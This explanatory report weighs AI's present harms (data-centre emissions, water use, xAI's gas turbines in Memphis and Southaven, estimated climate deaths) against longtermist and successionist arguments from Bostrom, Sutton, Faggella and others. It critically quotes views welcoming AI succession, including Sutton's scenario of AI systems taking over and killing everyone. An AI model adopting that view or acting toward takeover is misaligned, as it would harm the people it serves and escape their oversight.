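# AI's present harms weighed against the value of a cosmic future

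## What is the dispute, and who has said that present harms matter little?

Artificial intelligence harms people alive now. Data centres burn fuel and draw water, police forces and employers use AI to watch people, and some users have come to harm after long conversations with chatbots. Many technologists and some philosophers also believe that AI could lead to a cosmic future, in which human or artificial minds descended from Earth spread through space and last for a very long time. The dispute is over how much the present harms matter compared with that future, and in particular whether its value justifies disregarding them.

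A child with asthma who lives next to a data centre that runs on gas turbines may cough more this winter, because the turbines release nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, suggested to an invited audience at the New York Academy of Sciences that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it at the moment, he said, but if AI could carry it much further, perhaps people should let it. Sigal Samuel, who was in the audience, described the talk in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). A person could accept Faggella's suggestion and still object to the harm to the child. The dispute is over what this report calls the dismissal argument, which uses the size of the cosmic future as a reason to ignore such harm.

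### The ideas the argument uses

Most versions of the argument use expected value, the usual way to evaluate a gamble. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability: EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. A clinic that is certain to save 1,000 lives scores 1,000. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives scores 10,000, so it ranks higher, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. This is how a merely possible future can affect decisions about present needs.

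Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the overriding priority in our most important decisions. Someone who holds only the first view can divide their time between asteroid defence and air pollution, but a strong longtermist needs a special reason to work on air pollution.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (whether those people could recover). A recession in one country is local and "endurable", a genocide is local and "terminal", and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do severe and lasting damage to what it could become.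 That phrase is broader than "humanity", so if AI systems took over from humans and went on to do everything worth doing, Bostrom's definition might not class the event as a catastrophe.

AI succession means humanity handing the future over to AI systems, whether or not humans survive. A successionist thinks this would be good, or at least acceptable.

How much a future of happy machines could matter also depends on a distinction from population ethics. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains in total, so adding happy lives improves it. Creating a trillion contented AI minds would then be a gain vastly larger than the loss from the child's asthma. (Bostrom's estimates of how many minds the future could hold run past fifty digits.) On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for somebody who exists or will exist anyway. If the trillion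 minds never come about, nobody misses out, so their absence doesn't count against helping the child. A person-affecting theorist can still dread extinction, since it would kill people who exist.

### Page, Sutton and e/acc

The best-known successionist remark is an insult that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, directed at Elon Musk during an argument about digital minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reproduce an account of the argument in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Page expected humans to merge with machines one day, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. When Musk said that the machines would then destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Samuel dates the argument to 2015. A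 *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* dates it to 2017 and adds that Page thought it wrong to restrain digital minds. These are other people's accounts of a private argument, so the exact words are uncertain.

The charge of speciesism, used here as an insult, began in animal ethics. It rests on the principle that species alone should not determine how much a being's interests count. Under that principle, interests get equal weight regardless of species, so human interests still count. The principle offers no guidance on pollution or surveillance.

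Richard Sutton has spoken more explicitly, and in public. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, and he received the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, in March 2025. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he holds that "succession to AI is inevitable", that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that people should not resist. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him imagining the worst case, in which AI systems refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone, and then asking his listeners, "is it so bad?" He went on to say that humans succeeded earlier forms of life and that it is arrogant to think the human form should last for ever.

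Sutton claims both that succession is inevitable and that the result would be fine. These claims fit together oddly, because if succession were inevitable, resistance would be futile and there would be little need to persuade anyone of the second claim. His moral case depends on that claim, which he supports with an analogy to evolution. The analogy shows that replacement has happened before, but not whether it was good for anyone, least of all the predecessors.

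Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts on X as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. The movement urges people to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Samuel reports in Vox that Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" and speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Samuel takes this to mean that e/acc would build AI even at humanity's expense. The programme may well lead there, but the sentence she quotes is narrower, because someone can think silicon minds are as good as biological ones and still object to harming people.

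The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman of OpenAI once told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which reads more like banter than an ethical position. Andreessen's own argument differs in kind from Sutton's. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, he wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been suppressed, are a form of murder. He had in mind patients and people in car crashes, now and in the near future, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone ever leaving the solar system. But anyone who counts the deaths AI would have prevented also has to count the deaths it causes.

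### Faggella and the Worthy Successor

Faggella wants what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that humans themselves would want it to replace them. The New York gathering of September 2025 was a symposium on that idea. He told the audience that trying to preserve the species as it is would be silly. He contrasted moral aspirations tied to "23 chromosomes" with what he called "the cosmic questions", and the audience applauded loudly.

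The attendees held different views. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should stay a tool for human flourishing. Some attendees were transhumanists, who hope to preserve some version of humanity through longer lives, enhanced brains and perhaps uploaded minds. Others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind altogether. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and that only a select group would make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on. These are about the bluntest statements anyone has reported. Both people are anonymous because Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers in order to attend.

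On *Targeting AI*, a TechTarget podcast, Faggella said that election deepfakes, meaning fabricated video or audio of candidates, are probably less dangerous than people fear, and that the technology also has good uses. This is an estimate of the size of a harm, so evidence from elections could show it to be wrong, and it doesn't depend on the value of the cosmos. In the same episode he predicted that, once there is an AI as capable as a person, humanity would before long "fade out". He doubted that people would have much control over this, though they could perhaps arrange "a nice way of bowing out". In *AI After Us*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) listed near-term AI problems among the topics of his conversation with Faggella, along with succession scenarios to avoid and whether it matters if AI is sentient. Faggella therefore treats present problems as worth discussing, though he spends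 most of his energy on another subject.

It is unclear how many people hold this view. David A. Price, who wrote the *Wall Street Journal* essay, called it "a niche position in the AI world" with influential believers. Samuel writes that it is not a fringe view, and cites the presence at the symposium of people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Carson attended and disagreed. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that Faggella does not think the view is popular. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have good reason to emphasize the danger, write that only "a few" scientists and executives have called human extinction an acceptable tradeoff. In their experience, it is more common for people to be indifferent to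 the danger, even though they would not welcome the destruction of humanity.

The view also becomes more extreme as it is retold. Price described industry figures who are "untroubled by the possibility" that AI might push humanity aside. Landymore, covering Price's essay for the site Futurism, wrote that some of them are "pretty okay with" such an outcome, under the headline *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Being untroubled by an outcome is different from hoping for it, and each version got a little further from anything the people themselves had said.

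### "Mere ripples"

Bostrom is a harder case than Sutton or Faggella because he wrote his most notorious lines years before the current AI boom, in scholarly papers that anyone can check. Critics most often quote a phrase from his 2002 paper, which defined existential risk.

In the passage, Bostrom explains why human instincts cope badly with existential risks. People learned about risk by trial and error, he writes, from dangerous animals, poisonous foods, Chernobyl, earthquakes, two world wars, smallpox, the black plague and AIDS. He calls such events tragic for the people they strike, but says even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, because they did not significantly change the total amount of human suffering or happiness or settle the long-term fate of the species.

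Both of Bostrom's reasons are open to question. The Second World War killed some 60 million people, by a figure Yudkowsky has used, or roughly one in forty of everyone then alive. That is an insignificant change in total human suffering only if the total covers all of history, and perhaps the future too. Bostrom may have had doubts himself. When he reused the passage in a 2006 article on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he kept the claim about the fate of the species but left out the one about total suffering. The claim about fate is also doubtful, because in the same paper Bostrom identifies the first human-made existential risk as the first atomic bomb test, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. The Second World War produced the bomb, so by his own account, one of the "ripples" began the age of human-made existential risk. That makes it harder to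 dismiss present events as too small to affect the long run.

In 2021 the philosopher Émile P. Torres attacked this way of thinking in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs. Torres quoted the "mere ripples" sentence, including its acknowledgement that such events are tragic for the people affected, and concluded that longtermists trivialise past atrocities and give themselves a "moral excuse" to minimise future ones. Torres read the theory as implying that "we shouldn't be too concerned" even if a climate catastrophe killed billions of people, so long as civilisation recovered. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later gave a wider family of such ideas the acronym TESCREAL.

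Defenders of longtermism accused Torres of quoting selectively. Torres's use of the "ripples" sentence was mostly fair, since the paper does make the claim and Torres included the qualifying clause. But the *Current Affairs* article omits what Bostrom wrote a page earlier, that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is "acceptable or not very serious", and that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be "extremely horrible".

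A second quotation is weaker evidence of indifference to present harms. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, wrote that a disaster which broke down global civilisation without ending it for good would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quoted this but left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe differs in kind from such a collapse, although in our moral and practical attitudes "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Bostrom was therefore also warning readers against taking the lesser disaster lightly.

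On climate change, Bostrom cites the Stern Review, a study for the British government, which put the damage from unchecked warming at the equivalent of a permanent cut of 5 to 20% in consumption per head. He calls that "a huge harm" in absolute terms, but says other influences on growth will "completely" swamp it, since world output per head rose by some 860% in the twentieth century. Somebody whose income rose by 860% and then fell by a fifth would still have more than seven times the original amount. Torres presents the passage as a view from the standpoint of the universe, in which the miseries of this century matter little beside astronomical future value. But Bostrom is comparing the damage with a century of ordinary economic growth, and just before the passage he allows that the forecasts might well justify policies to limit warming. The problem with his comparison is that an average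 conceals who loses. Torres mentions the people of the Maldives, who may lose their country, and the 18 million Bangladeshis whom the climate may displace. A rise in world output per head does not compensate any of them unless they receive some of the money.

Torres also quotes Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four". The original sentence, in Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, begins "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was describing what a particular moral theory implies, so a reader who rejects the theory need not accept the priorities.

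Torres had a good answer to all this. The target was Bostrom's view, not Bostrom himself, and calling a lesser disaster "unimaginably bad" does not change how that view ranks it, because the ranking depends on existential risk. In an expected-value calculation, a harm's weight is the number someone enters for it, however the harm is described. The missing context shows that Bostrom did not call massacres trivial, but not that his framework would ever put preventing a massacre ahead of slightly reducing the odds of extinction. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to a longer critique by Torres, conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that newer statements of longtermism, above all Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, escape them.

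Later writers can mistake a critic's published reading of longtermism for the doctrine itself. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that libertarian technologists and longtermists embrace visions in which a bright future "justifies certain sacrifices in the present". He defines longtermism as giving priority to the survival and flourishing of future generations, even if this causes suffering today. He cites William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, for the first part of this definition and Torres, a critic, for the part about suffering. A reader in a hurry would take both parts as longtermists' own description of their view.

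### Longtermists who fear what successionists welcome

Belsunces Gonçalves's grouping also puts together people who disagree deeply about AI takeover. Many longtermists regard it as the worst thing that could happen. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways in which intelligent life might end includes a "badly programmed superintelligence" that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked in the process. He later wrote, in *Existential Risk*, that human activity accounts for the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future. According to figures reported by Torres, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue from the deaths of living people at least as much as from the far future, think that superintelligent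 AI would kill everyone, and they treat Sutton's calm about this as a symptom that needs explaining.

Bostrom counts some futures in which intelligence thrives as existential disasters. In what he calls a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared. A galaxy full of busy machines that cared about nothing would qualify. He also counts as a disaster the "crunch", in which human life goes on but never develops into anything posthuman. Longtermists who accept this view have a reason to want advanced technology eventually, to avoid permanent stagnation, and to want it built with great care, to avoid a worthless succession. Accelerationists also want the technology but have little patience with the demand for care.

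A person who accepts the large numbers can therefore conclude that AI should slow down. The numbers make the future important, but they do not show that the fastest route to it is the safest, let alone that the successors would be worth having.

### What exactly are they claiming?

People who seem to belittle present harms are often saying quite different things. Four claims need separating, because the objections to them differ.

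The mildest claim is that nobody can avoid what is coming. Sutton says this about succession, and Faggella comes close when he doubts that people will have much control. Musk, who had once warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, explained in June 2025 why he had stopped holding back: "it's happening whether I do it or not", and he would rather take part than watch. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same reasoning from the point of view of an OpenAI employee. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, Google would carry on, so one resignation changes nothing. This may be true of each person separately, but if everyone stopped, it would not happen. Nor does inevitability show that present harms matter little, just as a doctor who tells a patient that death is inevitable has not said that the pain is unimportant. And even if advanced AI is bound to arrive, it does not follow that this particular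 data centre has to run unfiltered turbines next to a child's bedroom.

Others say that AI's benefits will make up for the damage. Examples include Andreessen's argument about lives, and remarks by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and by Altman that AI's demand for energy will help to solve the energy problem. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries a great deal about AI, makes the more cautious claim that if people get AI right, every other risk becomes easier to manage. People can make this argument without discounting present harms, but it is a forecast and has to be judged on the evidence. Its weakness is that the people harmed now may not be the ones who benefit later. A cancer drug in 2040 would be a real benefit, but the child with asthma never agreed to be harmed for it and may not be helped by it.

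Longtermist philosophy can support only the claim that present harms count but the future outweighs them. This is the natural reading of Bostrom on disasters from which humanity could recover. It also fits the investor Peter Thiel's complaint in 2014 that people gave climate change far too much attention and AI "way too little". Such a ranking still gives the lower priority some weight. It can justify tolerating a harm only if there is a trade-off, so that preventing the harm would make a good cosmic future less likely. If a filter on the turbines would cost a little money and would not reduce the chance of that future, the future's size is no reason to leave the filter off. People who argue this way tend to show that the future is immense but only assume the trade-off.

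None of the people named here says outright that the present harms of AI do not count at all. The closest statement in philosophy is a line from an early version of a paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, which Torres's article quotes: in evaluating actions, one can often "simply ignore all the effects" of the first hundred or even thousand years. The sentence includes the hedge "in the first instance", and the next one describes short-run effects as little more than "tie-breakers", which still gives them some slight weight. Greaves and MacAskill were describing a shortcut for calculation, on the assumption that the later effects are so much larger that the early ones would seldom change the answer. There is still a fair reason to worry about the sentence, because someone who used the shortcut without checking the assumption would behave exactly as if present harms were worth nothing.

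Among successionists, the closest examples of saying that present harms matter little are the anonymous researcher who was content for humans not to survive and Sutton's question about everybody being killed. Both remarks are about extinction, not turbines, cameras or chatbots. Critics infer that anyone untroubled by the end of the species must also be untroubled by asthma. That is a reasonable guess about temperament, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person may accept that humans will one day give way to something better and still think it matters how people fare in the meantime. Faggella's hope for a nice way of bowing out makes little sense unless it matters how humans are doing as they go. Page's complaint about speciesism, taken literally, gives the child substantial weight, equal to that of a digital mind with the same interests.

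## How large are AI's environmental costs, and could AI repay them?

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. They also run services such as email, banking and film streaming, and the companies that own them rarely publish a breakdown of electricity by use. The best global estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Its April 2026 report, Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, put data-centre consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17% in a year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and one kilowatt-hour runs a small electric heater for an hour.

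The IEA separately counts "AI-focused" data centres, which contain large numbers of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Their electricity consumption rose by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That implies roughly 150 TWh for 2025, a little under a third of all data-centre electricity and about half of one per cent of the world's. This is a rough measure of AI's share, since ordinary data centres run some AI too.

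Forecasts are less certain. The April report projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand, and by November the agency's figure was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). If electricity use at AI-focused sites triples in five years, it will grow by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If it kept growing at 50%, these sites would use more than 1,100 TWh by 2030, more than the IEA expects for all data centres. The agency thinks shortages of memory chips, turbines, transformers and grid connections will prevent this.

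Developers' plans are a poor guide to future electricity use. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked the grid operator for over 230 gigawatts of connections, although demand in the state has never exceeded 85 gigawatts. Most of these projects cannot be built soon, if ever. The same caution applies to *Revealed*, an investigation by Nico Schmidt and Ella Joyner (2026), which found that Europe's planned data centres could raise electricity use tenfold.

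### One question and a whole industry

A question to a chatbot uses very little energy. Google puts the median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in two minutes. These are the companies' own figures, but a Microsoft Research estimate for large models was also 0.34. All three date from 2025 and are probably too high by now, because Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over one year.

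Somebody who asks ChatGPT 20 questions a day uses about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest American data centres ran on electricity that emitted 52% more carbon dioxide (CO2) than the national average, or about 560 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a year of questions would emit about 1.4 kilograms of CO2, about a hundredth of one per cent of the average American's roughly 16 tonnes a year. Cutting back on driving, heating or flying would reduce a person's footprint far more.

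This calculation excludes model training and applies only to short text questions. Making video, reasoning at length and "agentic" work, in which an AI carries out many steps by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. If each of those 20 daily requests took a thousand times as much, the yearly total would be 1.4 tonnes, nearly a tenth of the American's footprint. Few people use AI so heavily today, but agents can run unattended for hours, so the low figure for chatbots may not hold for long.

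Nobody can work out the industry's energy use from the per-query figure for chatbots, either. When Spencer and Singh tried, they assumed ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and a generous one watt-hour for each. That came to 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. The rest must go to other computing, including training, video, agents and business systems, but none of the companies that have published per-query figures has said how much goes to each. A person who gives up chatbots will therefore do almost nothing for the climate, but this doesn't show that the industry's footprint is small.

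AI's total electricity use can rise even as AI becomes more efficient, because people do more tasks when each one costs less. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, or more loosely the rebound effect. The IEA already assumes large efficiency gains in its projections and still expects AI's electricity use to rise sharply.

Water follows the same pattern. Google put the median Gemini prompt at 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, or about two litres a year for someone who asks 20 questions a day. That includes cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use. Researchers led from Cornell University forecast that the American AI boom would put significant stress on water supplies (Marshall, 2025, *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*). Their paper gives a range of 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres a year by 2030, including water used by power stations.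 A national total is not much use, because the harm depends on where the water comes from. A cooling system might do a lot of damage in a desert town even if it would do none beside a large lake.

### How much carbon?

The IEA estimated that data centres' electricity use emits 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year, compared with 41.6 billion tonnes worldwide, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). That is 0.4% of the total. If AI-focused sites emit in proportion to their electricity use, AI accounts for about 55 million tonnes. The agency's summary of its 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that data-centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, only about 2% of global power-sector emissions.

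American studies give larger numbers than those shares might suggest. Guidi and colleagues traced the power supply of 403 very large data centres between May 2024 and April 2025 and attributed more than 52 million tonnes of CO2 to them, or 1.1% of national emissions. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) covered 2,132 sites of all sizes and estimated 105 million tonnes. The United States has about half the world's data-centre capacity, so 105 million tonnes out of 180 million worldwide is not far out of proportion. These figures are the closest available to measurements, but they are still estimates, because data centres draw power from a grid and nobody can tell which power station supplied them.

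The companies' own reports also show emissions rising. Between 2024 and 2025, they rose by 16% at Amazon, 25% at Microsoft and, by the measure it uses for its climate goals, 18% at Google's parent, Alphabet. Data-centre firms have signed renewable energy contracts that now match almost half of the power the sector uses. Whether such a contract cuts emissions depends on whether the wind or solar farm would have existed without it, and on whether the farm generates power when the data centre needs it.

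Forecasts for the United States differ by a factor of ten or more. The most relevant here is from the *Financial Times*, which in August 2026 examined 60 of the largest data centres planned by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. OODA Loop's *Big Tech’s data centre boom poised to drive up carbon emissions* reports that these sites could emit 101.5 million tonnes a year once fully operational, as much as 24 million petrol cars. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey called this "a reasonable ballpark estimate". The columnist Mark Gongloff repeated the figure a month later in Newsday's *AI is already damaging human life. We gave it a head start* (2026), but described the sites as the 60 biggest under construction in the country. The *Financial Times* had examined only sites planned by the four companies, which excluded those of xAI and all other companies.

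The Cornell forecast is much lower, with the whole American AI build-out emitting as much as five to ten million cars. Others are much higher. Fortune (2026) carried an analysis of 99 gas power plants that developers have proposed for data centres. If run at normal rates, these would emit about 318 million tonnes a year, a fifth of what the American power industry emits now. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported an estimate from the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, that 32 plants in Texas alone could emit 287 million tons of greenhouse gases. That estimate comes from permit documents, which usually state the most a plant could emit, not what it is likely to.

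The very high figures assume that the plants get built. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, only about a fifth of the American projects for on-site gas power had even started clearing land, and the agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants worldwide by 2030. At typical rates for gas, even 27 gigawatts running day and night would emit roughly 100 million tonnes a year. The *Financial Times* figure therefore seems a sensible middle estimate for the next several years, though it assumes that power will come from today's mix of plants, which may change. Al Bayan's Arabic edition of the article (2026) adds that three-quarters of the utilities serving the 60 sites are planning or building gas plants, and that a third of those with coal plants have delayed closing them. A modern gas plant emits about as much per kilowatt-hour as the American average, so new gas would barely change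 the estimate. Keeping old coal plants open would raise it, and more wind and solar would lower it.

### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but other pollutants from power generation harm the people who live nearby. The case that has drawn the most attention involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In 2024 it built a data centre called Colossus in south Memphis, Tennessee, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood already surrounded by heavy industry. The grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI ran gas turbines without air permits, on the basis that temporary turbines did not need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines from the air in spring 2025. That July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15.

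For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI placed turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company had unlawfully installed and run dozens of them, as Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reported. The plaintiffs say the plant emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Formaldehyde causes cancer, and nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs. Nitrogen oxides also help form ozone in sunlight, which can trigger asthma attacks, and they turn into fine particles that damage the heart.

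The US government sided with xAI and claimed the power to end the suit on its own. In October 2026 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, which argued in part that the turbines counted as "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She held that they did not. xAI has also tried to pause the suit by telling an appeals court that the military relies on its model, Grok, for targeting, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reported. These arguments concern legal definitions and present-day defence, not the value of a cosmic future.

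By early November the case was going ahead, and the judge had not decided whether xAI broke the law. If the NAACP wins, it will have shown that the turbines ran illegally, but not how many people they made ill. Epidemiologists could estimate that number from the amount of pollution, the wind and the number of people living nearby, but identifying the particular children whose asthma the turbines worsened would be nearly impossible. Much of the harm was avoidable, because catalytic equipment removes most of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust, though it costs money and may add months of delay.

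### From tonnes to deaths

In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated how many people CO2 emissions will kill. He added a model of how temperature affects death rates to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. He then used the combined model to estimate how many more people would die by 2100 if the world emitted one extra tonne of CO2 in 2020. His central estimate was 0.000226 deaths, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes.

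For the 60 planned data centres, the sum is

101,500,000 tonnes ÷ 4,434 tonnes per death ≈ 22,900 deaths.

These deaths would result from one year of full operation. They would occur at various times between now and 2100, many of them in hot, poor countries. Ten years of operation would cause ten times as many deaths, if nothing else changed.

Both parts of this calculation could change a lot. Bressler's central figure assumes that emissions keep climbing and the world warms by about 4°C by 2100. Extra heat does more damage in a hotter world, so with strong climate policy his figure roughly halves, and the death toll drops to about 11,400. His model also includes only deaths from heat, minus the deaths from cold that warming prevents. Adding deaths from floods, failed harvests and wars, and all deaths after 2100, would probably raise the number.

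The evidence on heat and health is uncertain. Bressler's high estimate is three times his central one and would give almost 69,000 deaths a year. His low estimate is below zero, meaning that milder winters would save more people than hotter summers would kill, so these data centres could cause no net deaths from temperature. The middle of the range is much more likely than either end.

The choice of emissions figure matters about as much:

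| One year's emissions | Million tonnes of CO2 | Deaths by 2100, central rate | Deaths at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres worldwide, 2025 (rough) | 55 | 12,400 | 6,200 |
| 403 large US data centres, 2024–25 | 52 | 11,700 | 5,900 |
| US AI build-out by 2030, Cornell forecast | 24–44 | 5,400–9,900 | 2,700–5,000 |
| 60 planned US sites | 101.5 | 22,900 | 11,400 |
| 99 proposed US gas plants | 318 | 71,700 | 35,900 |

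The first row is probably the fairest estimate of the harm AI does now, at about 6,000 to 12,000 eventual deaths for each year of operation, before subtracting the emissions AI might prevent. The 22,900 figure is a forecast for data centers that mostly don't exist yet, and some of their work won't involve AI.

The figure of 0.000226 deaths per tonne is an expected value, calculated in the same way as the value of a small reduction in existential risk. Longtermists who multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes therefore cannot consistently object when others multiply this small risk by a hundred million tonnes.

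Bressler counted only the effects of temperature, so ordinary air pollution adds to this harm. Gongloff cites an estimate by former US Environmental Protection Agency staff that looser pollution rules, brought in partly to help data centres, could cost Americans $21 billion a year in illness. He also reports that in Iowa, where coal's share of electricity rose from 20.5% to 26% in a year, fine-particle emissions rose by more than half at each of the two biggest utilities. Data centres were only part of the reason for Iowa's increase, and the $21 billion covers many rules, so neither can be attributed to AI alone.

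### Schmidt's bet

In October 2024, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt gave the best-known defence of AI's environmental impact. He said the world would miss its climate targets anyway, so he would rather bet on AI fixing the climate than hold AI back and still have the problem.

If AI directly emits 55 million tonnes a year, it would have to cut the rest of the world's emissions by only about 0.13% to break even. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories and grids more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what it expects all data centres to use in 2030. The economist Nicholas Stern, who led the review of climate costs that Bostrom cited, and his colleagues were more optimistic. They estimated in 2025 that AI could cut emissions from power, transport and food by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035,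 many times what data centres emit.

Those are estimates of what AI could do if people used it that way. The IEA says they depend on removing barriers to wider use, and its survey of energy companies found that many lack staff with the right skills. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that, as a result, data centres are going up much faster than people are adopting the climate tools. A system that spots a failing transformer also doesn't need a gigawatt data centre built for chatbots, so the savings are a weak argument for building every site on the list.

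AI also helps companies find and pump oil. Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees, estimated that AI's boost to fossil-fuel companies would raise global emissions by nearly 5%, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. Five per cent of global emissions is about two billion tonnes, more than ten times what data centres emit. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reported that the Alpines found a net increase across a range of scenarios, even after counting the help AI gives to renewable energy.

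How far to trust this depends on the oil market. Cheaper drilling in one place partly replaces drilling elsewhere, so only the extra oil that people burn adds to emissions. Still, counts of AI's climate benefits should include oil, and most leave it out entirely.

AI could also raise emissions by making the world richer, because people would make, buy and travel more. Researchers at MIT put the direct warming from AI and data centres at about a tenth of a degree by 2100, but if AI also raised the world's output by 25%, warming in 2100 would go from 3.3°C to 3.6°C (MIT Sloan, 2026). This is the rebound effect across the whole economy. The IEA expects a weaker effect in the nearer term, with AI-driven growth adding 1 to 4% to energy demand in 2035. In fairness to Schmidt, richer people also survive heat better because they can afford air conditioning and hospitals, so the growth that caused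 the extra 0.3°C would also give people some protection against it.

Timing makes it harder for AI to repay its environmental costs, because the emissions happen now and any inventions would come later. CO2 stays in the air for centuries, so a better battery in 2040 would do nothing about the heat that this year's emissions cause in 2035. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* raises the same worry about AI growing faster than the supply of clean power. Ireland may already be an example. The energy researcher Hannah Daly found that its data-centre boom had offset the climate gains from new renewables in the power sector, according to e-mc2.gr's *‘Just an unbelievable amount of pollution’*. A future AI might find a cheap way to remove carbon from the air, which would limit later harm but could not help anyone who had died in the meantime.

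If Schmidt is right that the world will miss its climate targets, that is a reason to be more careful with emissions, which counts against his conclusion. In Bressler's model, each tonne emitted would then kill about twice as many people as it would under strong climate policy, because it would add heat to a hotter world.

Schmidt's bet also offers only two options, letting AI grow without limits or holding it back and keeping the climate problem. A government could instead require new data centres to bring new clean power with them, or charge for carbon emissions, while AI researchers continue their work on batteries. This might slow the build-out somewhat, but it would do very little harm to Schmidt's plan unless a delay of a year or two determined whether climate change was solved, and he gave no reason to think it would.

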